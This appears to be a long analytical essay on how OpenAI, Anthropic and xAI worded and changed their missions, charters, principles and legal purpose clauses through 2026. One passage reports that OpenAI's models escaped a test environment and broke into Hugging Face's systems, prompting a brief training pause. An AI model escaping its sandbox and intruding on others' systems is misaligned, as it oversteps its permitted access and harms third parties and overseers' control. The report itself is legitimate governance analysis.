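In a December 2024 post about why it wanted a new structure, OpenAI wrote that it had "rephrased our mission" to its present form in 2019 and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Gioino quotes this passage and presents it as OpenAI's response to the changes in its returns, given when it announced the restructuring. OpenAI wrote the post eleven months before Altman signed the return without "safely", so the passage cannot directly explain that edit.

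OpenAI's earlier statements do support its case in another way. The short sentence was already its public mission in 2018, when it published its Charter, and OpenAI used the sentence again in 2019 when it announced its for-profit arm. Even the return for 2020, in its description of the year's work, gave the mission as developing AGI "that benefits humanity", without the word "safe". On this view, the longer statement was outdated wording from 2016 that OpenAI had edited several times and, in 2025, replaced with the mission it used everywhere else.

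This is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent a mission without safety in 2025. It is also the most likely explanation for the edit, since lawyers review all of an organisation's documents during a restructuring, and inconsistent mission statements would be an obvious thing to fix. The change from "build" to "ensure" also suits a foundation that mainly makes grants. The nonprofit had one employee in 2024, and its for-profit affiliates were building the models.

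The explanation has gaps, however. If the short sentence had been the real mission since 2018, it is odd that OpenAI thoroughly rewrote the longer one for 2021 and then added "safely" for 2022. Someone evidently thought the word worth including. The 2024 return uses only the first half of the 2019 passage that Gioino quotes. It omits the second half, where OpenAI said it planned to achieve its mission mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" and sharing the benefits widely. The public mission has also varied more than this account suggests. In October 2022, OpenAI's careers page gave it as building "safe" AGI.

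OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires "simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world", a statement Ebrahim quotes. In the 2024 return, a few lines below the new mission, OpenAI also refers to the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", and it ends the same passage by promising "safe, effective, and productive" AI. But a company can edit its website whenever it likes, and the passage in the return is a description of the year's work rather than a statement of purpose. A regulator or court that wanted to know OpenAI's stated purpose would naturally look at the mission statement.

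None of this explains the loss of the phrase about financial return, which had been in all eight earlier returns. OpenAI kept it for years after creating a for-profit arm, when it could argue that the nonprofit itself was still unconstrained by a need for financial return. That argument became harder to make in 2025, when Taylor put the Foundation's stake in the Group at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would receive more shares if the Group reached a certain valuation. The Foundation now had a large financial interest in the company's success, so removing the phrase made the tax return more accurate. That makes it better evidence of a real change than the removal of "safely", though the change was to OpenAI's structure, which OpenAI had announced.

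Commentators paid less attention to the promise that AI's benefits would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which OpenAI cut in the same edit. The phrase "all of humanity" still implies wide distribution, but not even distribution. If everyone benefited a little from AGI while a few people gained enormously, that would satisfy the new mission but not the old one.

### What OpenAI did about safety

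If safety had become less important to OpenAI, there should be signs of it in how the company staffed its teams, spent its money and released its products.

The main evidence for Ebrahim's view is that OpenAI has closed several safety teams. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on leaving that safety had become a lower priority than products. That October OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Ebrahim also cites a report by Platformer, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team in February 2026.

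OpenAI closed the first two teams before Altman signed the return for 2023, which still contained "safely". Having the word in the mission statement therefore didn't prevent the closures, and its removal a year later can't have led to them. The timing fits equally well with OpenAI changing its priorities before its wording and with the people who wrote the tax return having little to do with the people who ran the safety teams. The lawsuits have the same timing problem, because any harm that OpenAI's products did between mid-November 2023 and mid-November 2025 happened while "safely" was in its latest return.

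Closing a team also doesn't always end its work, because a company can move the researchers elsewhere. The number of people working on safety and the computing power available to them would be much better measures. Leike's testimony is valuable because he saw how OpenAI allocated both, but he was describing the company in 2024, and his testimony doesn't explain why OpenAI edited a form in 2025.

Other evidence from 2024 is more favourable to OpenAI. It set up a Safety and Security Committee the month it dissolved the Superalignment team. According to the return, the committee spent 90 days on recommendations about governance, security and transparency, and OpenAI adopted them.

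The nonprofit's grants also went mostly to safety. The 2024 return, which dropped "safely" from the mission, lists $7.6 million in grants. About $6.3 million of that, more than four-fifths, was for AI safety research, including $4.9 million in "Superalignment" grants to universities and a research group. The nonprofit may have promised some of this money before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. The grants equaled only about a tenth of one percent of the $6.6 billion the company raised that year.

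OpenAI has sometimes slowed down on safety grounds since then. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the company wanted to do more safety tests. The decision made sense because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI released the model in August, so it lost only a few weeks in a competitive market. A long pause, or a decision to abandon a profitable product, would be stronger evidence.

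OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that safety became a lower priority inside the company in 2024, but very little evidence that it fell further when OpenAI changed the mission statement. OpenAI has made no known decision that the old mission statement would have prevented and the new one allowed. The case is weaker than Google's, because Google later accepted military work that its deleted exclusions would have made hard to justify.

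Tax returns may be a poor guide to OpenAI's mission. In an article carried by WTOP, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in nonprofits, warned that these forms are badly suited to showing what OpenAI does and how far it serves its charitable mission. The nonprofit reported revenue of $691,271 for 2024, and nearly all of OpenAI's business took place in other companies.

### The return for 2025

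The Foundation's return for 2025 was due on 16 November 2026, assuming it took the usual six-month extension. The return does not appear to have been public by early December, so there is no new mission statement to compare yet.

OpenAI will probably keep the short mission statement. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) repeated it almost word for word in March, a month after the criticism. The tax return's description of the year's work may be more informative. In the return for 2024, that description still included the phrase "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI also cut "uncompromised principles of safety" from that part of the form, and no one remarked on it.

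## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its 2026 principles

The short mission sentence in OpenAI's 2024 tax return also appears near the top of its Charter, a statement of about 400 words that the company published in April 2018. The Charter's most unusual commitment is to stop competing with another AGI project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious and likely to build AGI first. On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a longer text by Sam Altman, "Our principles", which does not contain that commitment. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter or explain how the two texts relate.

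### What OpenAI promised in 2018

In the Charter, OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so. It then makes commitments under four headings.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. OpenAI also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

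Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to researching how to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt the results. It worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. OpenAI therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

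OpenAI argues under "Technical leadership" that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It promises under "Cooperative orientation" to work with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its research, though OpenAI expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns.

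Under the Charter, OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge but also be prepared to step aside for a rival. These aims conflict, but the Charter reconciles them through the mission, which OpenAI can fulfill without building AGI itself.

OpenAI repeated the promise in 2019 when it announced its for-profit arm, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received smaller payouts or none.

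The promise may already have been weaker than it looked. While OpenAI was negotiating a Microsoft investment that year, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping this promise at the top. Altman agreed, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. As the deal was closing, however, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud.

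Tech Brew notes that the investigation drew on notes by Amodei, who now leads a direct competitor and so has a stake in this account. A veto over mergers also wouldn't stop OpenAI from assisting a rival in other ways, such as by sharing research. But if the account is right, OpenAI made its promise harder to keep while leaving the Charter unedited. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found the text unchanged since at least March 2019.

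### Altman's five principles

In the 2026 text, OpenAI describes two possible futures. In one, a handful of companies control superintelligence. In the other, which OpenAI thinks is much better, people hold that power in a decentralised way. OpenAI then sets out five principles.

- **Democratization:** OpenAI will resist AI's potential to concentrate power. It wants everyone to have access to AI, and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about it.
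- **Empowerment:** OpenAI will give users wide freedom while minimising harm, including catastrophic harm and "corrosive societal effects". It will be cautious when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in.
- **Universal prosperity:** Governments may need new economic models, and the world needs far more AI infrastructure. Altman uses this principle to defend things OpenAI does that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue.
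- **Resilience:** No lab can handle every risk alone. If AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, for instance, society will need defences that work against any pathogen. OpenAI says it will make significant use of its Foundation's resources for such work.
- **Adaptability:** OpenAI will update its positions as it learns, and will be open about changes to its principles.

The table shows what happened to each of the Charter's commitments.

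| Charter, 2018 | Nearest text, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same mission, without the definition of AGI | Kept |
| Consider the mission fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it | None. OpenAI instead aims to give "truly general AI" to as many people as it can | Absent |
| Use influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and avoid enabling harm or undue concentration of power | Resist the concentration of power, widen access and minimise harm | Mostly kept |
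| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity, with minimal conflicts of interest | None | Absent |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and spread it across the field | "Make safe systems" and "continue to do great work on technical alignment" | Weakened |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and assist it | None. OpenAI expects to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" at times | Absent |
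| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | No explicit commitment, but a defence of heavy spending on infrastructure | Implied |
| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks | Kept |
| Provide public goods, including research | Help to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure; nothing on publishing research | Weakened |
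| None | User autonomy, new economic models, democratic decisions about AI, and openness about changes to the principles | New |

OpenAI kept its commitment against concentrating power in a form that suits its business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's alternative to control by a few companies is for many people to use AGI, not for many providers to compete. Those people could all be using OpenAI's AGI. The Charter's wording would also permit that, but its promise to assist a rival allowed for a future in which another company's system mattered most.

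OpenAI's 2026 principles omit its 2018 promise to minimise conflicts of interest. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both its nonprofit and company boards. Not For Private Gain observes that both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. This may create a conflict of interest, although large companies often have customers on their boards.

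Altman also discusses GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) OpenAI had hesitated to release. He calls that "a misplaced worry", but says it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing AI in stages. OpenAI had predicted in the Charter that safety concerns would make it publish less. By 2026 it was citing its hesitation over GPT-2, one of its best-known acts of restraint, as an example of excessive caution, though it also said it would err on the side of caution in future.

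### Press claims about the new text

OpenAI's mission sentence is almost word for word the one in the Charter, so Desmarais was wrong to call the principles a "new mission statement". The headline of heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) is wrong for the same reason. TechRadar thought the post read more like Altman's personal mission statement, since he is the only person credited. That was fair in April, but by June OpenAI was presenting the five principles as the company's own.

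Digital Today reports that Business Insider counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new text. The count is correct, and because the new text is more than twice as long, the term's frequency fell by even more than the count. The two remaining mentions are in the mission sentence and the phrase "other AGI efforts". Altman also uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" once each, and neither term is in the Charter.

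Some evidence supports Desmarais's view that AGI had become less of a concern for OpenAI. Earlier that month, Altman had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", so he may have avoided the word on purpose. The day after publishing the principles, OpenAI also announced new terms with Microsoft. For years, the companies' agreement had been that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

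OpenAI has reduced its use of the term "AGI", and reaching AGI apparently no longer has any effect under its main commercial contract, but the company is still trying to build very powerful systems. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman later said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. In June the company asked Congress to prioritise monitoring of "recursive self improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones.

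Business Insider's comparison, reposted by index.vn (2026), describes a "180-degree shift" on competition. It correctly notes that the promise to step aside is missing, but a full reversal would mean OpenAI saying it would never help a rival, and in the new text OpenAI expects some cooperation. The comparison also says that OpenAI implicitly puts being competitive above AI for everyone, and quotes Altman's remark that OpenAI might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This misreads Altman, who was saying that OpenAI might restrict its users' freedom (empowerment) so that society can better cope with AI's risks (resilience).

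According to the same comparison, the commitments have become vaguer, and the Charter centred on the phrases "we will", "we commit" and "we expect". The conclusion is mostly right, but the phrases are poor evidence for it. OpenAI used forms of "commit" five times in the Charter and only once in 2026, when it committed to "doing our part to make the future better than the past". But it used "we will" more often in 2026 than in 2018, and "we expect" once in each. The new text is vaguer mainly in what OpenAI says it will do. For example, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had failed to "resist the potential of this technology".

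### Two promises about other developers

caput, in *Their principles*, calls the 2018 promise the "merge clause", although the Charter requires assistance, not a merger. Its closest counterpart is Altman's statement that "there will be periods" when OpenAI needs to collaborate with others on serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

| | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
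| Who acts | OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting | OpenAI, governments, international agencies and other AGI developers work together |
| Trigger | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project is close to building AGI first, typically with better-than-even odds within two years | OpenAI needs others' help with serious alignment, safety or societal problems |
| What OpenAI gives up | Its attempt to get there first | Time, until it has "sufficiently solved" the problems |
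| Strength | A commitment | An expectation |
| Could outsiders recognise a breach? | In a clear case, yes | Hardly ever |

The Charter's promise is firmer, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI can decide whether a rival is "value-aligned", and it describes the two-year test only as what a typical trigger "might be". The rival must also be on course to build AGI before OpenAI does, so if Altman expects his own company to have AGI within months, OpenAI can answer that nobody is ahead of it. Still, if a rival with a strong safety record were plainly ahead and OpenAI kept competing, people could ask the company to explain which condition the rival had failed to meet.

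The 2026 statement is a forecast, so OpenAI cannot break it in the same way. If OpenAI never slowed down to work with anyone, it could say the need had not arisen.

The new text is broader in one respect, though. The Charter's promise to assist a rival applies only when the rival is ahead, so it would never make OpenAI pause while it was in the lead. The 2026 statement envisages OpenAI holding back its own work whether or not it leads, and it includes a role for governments, which the promise does not. If OpenAI meant the statement as a commitment, it could matter more than the older promise, because the leading developer has the most power to set the pace of development.

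In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August it said it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI could describe this as one of the periods Altman had expected. A critic could reply that the pause was short, that OpenAI largely decided for itself when to resume, and that the incident had left it little choice but to slow down. The principles can't settle the dispute because they don't specify who judges whether the company has "sufficiently solved" a problem.

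There is better evidence that OpenAI sometimes delays its products. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. The public doesn't know when or why these delays happened, so the testimony is weak evidence of whether the April text made any difference.

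Neither OpenAI's Charter nor its new principles include a figure for safety work, such as a share of computing power, which makes a broken promise much harder to spot. OpenAI did give a figure when it promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. The New Yorker's investigation found that the team had reportedly received far less, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*.

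In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a rule that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Downes, a commentator on education and technology, quotes the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) and calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because if developers agreed on a threshold in advance, outsiders would have something to check. But the proposal cannot constrain anyone until developers reach such an agreement, whereas OpenAI could keep its 2018 promise on its own.

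OpenAI's view of competition also changed. In the Charter, the company worried about competition in the last stage before AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that commercial competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". The two views are compatible if competition is useful early and dangerous late, but then a developer needs a way to recognise when the late stage has begun, and the Charter's two-year trigger was a rough attempt at this.

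### Which text is in force?

The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website after April. A copy from June 2026 has all four sets of commitments, and Not For Private Gain found it still posted in September, with the promise to assist a rival intact. In November, Lévesque (2026) quoted its line about fiduciary duty as OpenAI's stated purpose in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, but gave October 2025 as the date of the last visit to the page, so the September check is better evidence. There are no reports that OpenAI has taken the Charter down since then.

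OpenAI also has obligations to state officials that involve the Charter. To restructure in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. According to Delaware News (2025), one of Delaware's conditions was that the new company have the same mission as the nonprofit, including using "the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry it out. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Not For Private Gain cites a paragraph of that agreement as requiring the company to publish the Charter.

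On a plain reading, the principles OpenAI agreed to use include the promise to assist a rival, because the Charter lists that promise under a heading that OpenAI commits to follow. But Delaware's announcement identifies the Charter by its web address, without a date or version, so if OpenAI edited the page, it could argue that the condition now referred to the new text. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission, but it is unclear whether editing the Charter would count as such a change.

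It is harder to establish whether OpenAI regards the promise as binding. The Charter still describes its contents, in the present tense, as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (May 2025), OpenAI assured California's attorney general of its "ongoing commitment to its founding principles", a phrase too broad to show whether it considers the promise binding. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now sees the promise. The group asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on the mission and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

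When OpenAI addresses policymakers, it cites its 2026 principles. OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda of 3 June with the mission and the "five core principles that shape how we build AI", and did not mention the Charter. The web page *Our approach to public policy* does the same, and reduces each principle to a single line.

Both shortened versions of the principles that OpenAI wrote for these readers also omit the statement about collaborating with other AGI efforts before proceeding and the promise of openness about changes. The June agenda does suggest that policymakers consider international bodies to coordinate on AI risks, but a legislator who read only the agenda would not learn that OpenAI had ever offered to stop competing, or that it expected to hold back its own work at times.

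The Charter therefore has the stronger formal status, while OpenAI uses the 2026 principles in practice. This could suit the company, which can cite the Charter when asked whether it has kept its agreements with the states, and the five principles when explaining what it is doing now. OpenAI may not have planned this, but it could end the ambiguity by adding one sentence at the top of either page.

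### The promise to be open about changes

OpenAI promised in the new text to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. The post is dated, and Altman partly explains why the principles changed by saying that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and must adapt to an unpredictable future. But he doesn't explain how they differ from the Charter, which he never names, or say which of its commitments he left out.

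OpenAI has two possible defences. The promise may apply only to changes made after 26 April. Or, if the Charter remains in force, OpenAI may have added principles without dropping any, so it had nothing to list. The second defence requires OpenAI to accept that it is still bound to assist a rival. If it no longer accepts that, it changed a principle without saying so on the same day it promised to disclose such changes.

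OpenAI only partly disclosed this change. It announced the new text prominently but left reporters to find the omissions, much as Google had with its AI Principles. Google replaced its list, however, while OpenAI's older promise is still public on a page that OpenAI describes as current. OpenAI can list changes when it wants to, as it did for its Model Spec in October 2026.

### The date of publication

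OpenAI published the principles just before jury selection in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its founding purpose. A post about sharing power widely and making everyone prosperous was useful publicity at that moment, but its value in court is less clear. The suit was about promises OpenAI had made years earlier, which a new post could not change, and Musk's lawyers could have used the omission of the Charter's most self-sacrificing promise against the company.

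Other events could explain the date equally well. The New Yorker had published its investigation about three weeks earlier, and OpenAI announced its new terms with Microsoft the day after the principles came out. The Decoder wrote that the principles were probably also an indirect response to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which had led some users to boycott ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had several reasons to explain itself in public, but the date doesn't show which of them mattered or why Altman left out the promise to assist a rival. Drafts from before the trial date was set, or testimony from people who worked on the text, would be much better evidence.

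## Legal purpose clauses at Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, and who can enforce them

OpenAI can edit the web pages that hold its Charter and its five principles at any time, subject to what it has agreed with state officials. A purpose clause is the sentence or two in a company's certificate of incorporation that sets out, in law, what the company exists to do. It is harder to change, because the company must follow a legal procedure and file the new wording with a state. Even so, xAI had given up its legal commitment to benefit society by May 2024, and the public did not find out for about 15 months.

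### What a purpose clause does

Most business corporations have purpose clauses that allow any lawful activity. Their directors can therefore change the business as they like, and nobody has grounds to argue that they have strayed from the company's purpose.

A nonprofit's clause is much more restrictive. Donors give money, and the government forgoes tax, so that the organisation will pursue its stated purpose. If it spends its assets on something else, a state attorney general can sue. A nonprofit that rewords its clause may still have to spend the money it raised under the old one on the old purpose. In 1977 a California court ruled that a charity founded to run a hospital could not lease the hospital out and spend the rent on clinics, although clinics are charitable too.

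Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the company explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The directors must consider the public benefit but need not put it first.

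A company's legal purpose can still matter when it receives a high takeover offer. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation might also have had to weigh other interests.

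Who can amend a purpose clause depends on the kind of organisation. At a Delaware nonprofit without voting members, the board can usually amend it alone. At a Delaware public benefit corporation, the stockholders must also approve the change. Until 2020, dropping the public benefit required two-thirds of the votes, but now an ordinary majority is enough unless the certificate requires more.

The state then files the new certificate without announcing it. Delaware's free online search confirms that a company exists and when it was formed, but anyone who wants to read the certificate has to buy a copy. An amendment therefore usually comes to light only when an outsider buys the documents and then buys them again later.

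### Anthropic: from "improvement" to "long term benefit"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the conduct of AI companies, did this for Anthropic and shared the certificates in an online folder. When asked in February 2026 whether Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's changing tax returns, Willison (2026) found the folder by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic said in its 2021 certificate that it would responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, it used "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Willison found this change much less interesting than OpenAI's edits, which seems fair. Anthropic kept "responsibly", the only word in either version that suggests caution, and didn't mention safety in either.

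The change could matter in practice if Anthropic held back a powerful model for a year. That would delay technological improvement, which the 2021 clause named as a goal. Under the later clause, Anthropic's directors could more easily argue that the delay was itself a long-term benefit. They could probably have defended it under the old clause too, by pointing to the word "responsibly".

Anthropic words its mission differently outside its state filings. One version is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Drake Thomas, who paid Delaware $60 for the March 2025 certificate, prefers that wording to the legal one but doesn't expect the difference to matter very much. However, Anthropic could help the world through a safe transition without building any models, for example by doing research that others use, whereas its legal purpose is to develop and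 maintain advanced AI. A decision to stop building models would fit awkwardly with that purpose.

Anthropic used another version when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. It told investors that it strives "to help bring humanity safely into an era" in which AI has enormous influence (quoted in Ortutay). This wording includes "safely", but "strive to help" commits the company only to effort, not to a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing as a whole plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Lawyers try to avoid promises in a prospectus, so some of this caution would be there whatever Anthropic's priorities were.

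Anthropic's legal purpose did not change during preparations for the share sale. Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the same "long term benefit" wording after that amendment. On the front of the prospectus, Anthropic gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

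In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company spelled out what it takes the clause to mean. It promises to publish such a report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. Anthropic measures itself under five headings:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice "backstopped by law".
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
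- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These headings are far more specific than the purpose clause, and outsiders can argue about whether Anthropic is meeting them. But Anthropic chose them, and it could choose others next year without a stockholder vote. The easiest way to check for a change will be to compare them with the headings in next year's report. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not ask the right questions about public benefit or understand how to measure it.

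### The same purpose, with different people to guard it

Anthropic changed other parts of its certificate more than the purpose clause, and some of those changes affect who can hold the company to its purpose. That role is meant to belong mainly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

Between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a provision under which certain decisions, listed in a private agreement with investors, could require the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or 61% of the board. The Trust was then assigned three of the five seats, or 60%, which would not have been enough. Thomas found this somewhat concerning because the private list might include decisions as important as dismissing the chief executive. According to loops, the provision is no longer in the certificate.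 Anthropic apparently did not announce either the addition or the removal.

Before the share sale, according to loops, the Trust elected four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those seats was vacant. Ortutay reports that under the arrangement in the filing, the Trust elects three directors directly. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Anthropic still counts the seventh as elected by the Trust, and so tells investors that the Trust elects a majority. Gadinis doubts that the trustees could remove a majority if they disagreed with how the directors were running the company. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

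The wording of Anthropic's purpose clause has been stable since the early 2020s, but the Trust's ability to act on it looks weaker after the filing than before it. For years, outsiders couldn't judge that ability properly because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the voting agreement. In October loops was still asking for both, and thought the company might release them as part of the sale.

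Going public should make unannounced amendments much harder. A listed US company must attach its certificate of incorporation to its public filings and generally report any amendment within four business days, so people won't need to pay $60 to learn of a change.

### xAI: a benefit corporation for 14 months at most

xAI registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Nine months later, Peterson (2023), in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, reported that the company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, according to a filing from late November. It isn't clear whether xAI had that status from the start. Nevada's Business Portal's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from that April, lists ordinary for-profit articles filed on the first day, and these may or may not have included a benefit purpose.

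xAI's legal purpose, as quoted by The Decoder, was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's statute defines "general public benefit" in almost the same words. xAI had therefore adopted standard text that would suit any kind of business and contains nothing about AI, safety or truth.

The status required xAI to assess its effect on society and the environment each year and publish the result. The Decoder writes that an outsider had to do the assessment, but such laws usually require a company to assess itself against a standard written by an outsider. Enforcement was weak either way, because the people the benefit was meant for had no right to sue if xAI failed to pursue it. Only the company, its directors and certain shareholders could do so.

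In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had ended its status as a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. xAI did not resume that status when it merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025. It was therefore a benefit corporation for at most 14 months, and possibly for less than six.

xAI made no announcement, and people went on describing it as a benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) did so on 5 May 2025, almost a year after the change, in an article about OpenAI's plans to restructure. That is an easy mistake to make. Reporters had found the status in a state filing in 2023, and they had no reason to think that a second filing had cancelled the first.

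This is the clearest quiet change among the legal texts. It's also embarrassing, because Musk sued OpenAI that February for abandoning its public mission, and xAI had dropped its own by about ten weeks later at the latest. OpenAI had raised donations as a charity, whereas xAI had always been a business with investors, but both had stated a public purpose.

xAI has given no known explanation for ending its benefit corporation status. This is very unlikely to have been an accident, since it would take a deliberate filing and normally a shareholder vote. xAI may have wanted to avoid publishing yearly reports or to simplify later mergers. Its priorities may also have changed, but the old purpose clause was so general that it's hard to name anything xAI has done since that the clause would have prevented.

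### Through the merger with SpaceX

When xAI launched in 2023, it said its goal was to understand "the true nature of the universe". SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes the mission in the prospectus SpaceX issued that May, which still includes the aim "to understand the true nature of the universe", listed between settling other planets and spreading consciousness to the stars.

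SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, filed in Texas, defines the company's purpose as "to engage in any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation. SpaceX could sell its rockets and AI models and enter an unrelated business without amending the certificate.

xAI's advertised mission, which was never legally binding, is now in the prospectus of a much larger company, but its legal purpose disappeared two years earlier. Someone watching only the company's website would not have noticed. Outsiders caught most of the changes at OpenAI and Google by comparing public pages, but that method can't detect a change to the certificate when the page stays the same.

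### OpenAI: from open source to "all of humanity"

OpenAI's first certificate, from December 2015, described a nonprofit that would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. OpenAI said the technology would benefit the public and that the nonprofit "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI also said the nonprofit was not organised for anyone's private gain.

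By 2020 OpenAI had restated its certificate of incorporation. Its specific purpose was now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", including by carrying out or funding AI research. The new version said OpenAI might also support efforts to distribute the technology safely, but it no longer mentioned open source. Around the same time, OpenAI's tax return dropped the company's wish to "openly share" its plans, and by then OpenAI was limiting GPT-3 to approved developers. The removal of the open-source line fits the company's later behaviour better than any of its other deletions.

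OpenAI's original promise to open source its technology was weaker than people sometimes suggest. It said only that it would "seek to" do so "when applicable", and didn't say who would decide when that was. A company could publish nothing for years and still maintain that it had kept to those terms.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it gave the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, the same mission as the nonprofit, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the nonprofit's certificate, this mission is a charitable purpose that limits how the nonprofit can use its assets. In OpenAI Group's certificate, it is a public benefit that directors would normally balance against other interests, but two attorneys general insisted on an exception.

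### What Delaware and California required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its plan, because its companies are incorporated in Delaware and its charitable assets are in California. Fortune reported in May 2025 that former employees and other charities had petitioned them to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and block the restructuring. That month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the business from the nonprofit's control. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, the negotiations took 18 months.

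Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions on 28 October 2025. Several of them concern the mission and safety:

- The Group's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and OpenAI must use the principles in its Charter to carry it out.
- On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission.
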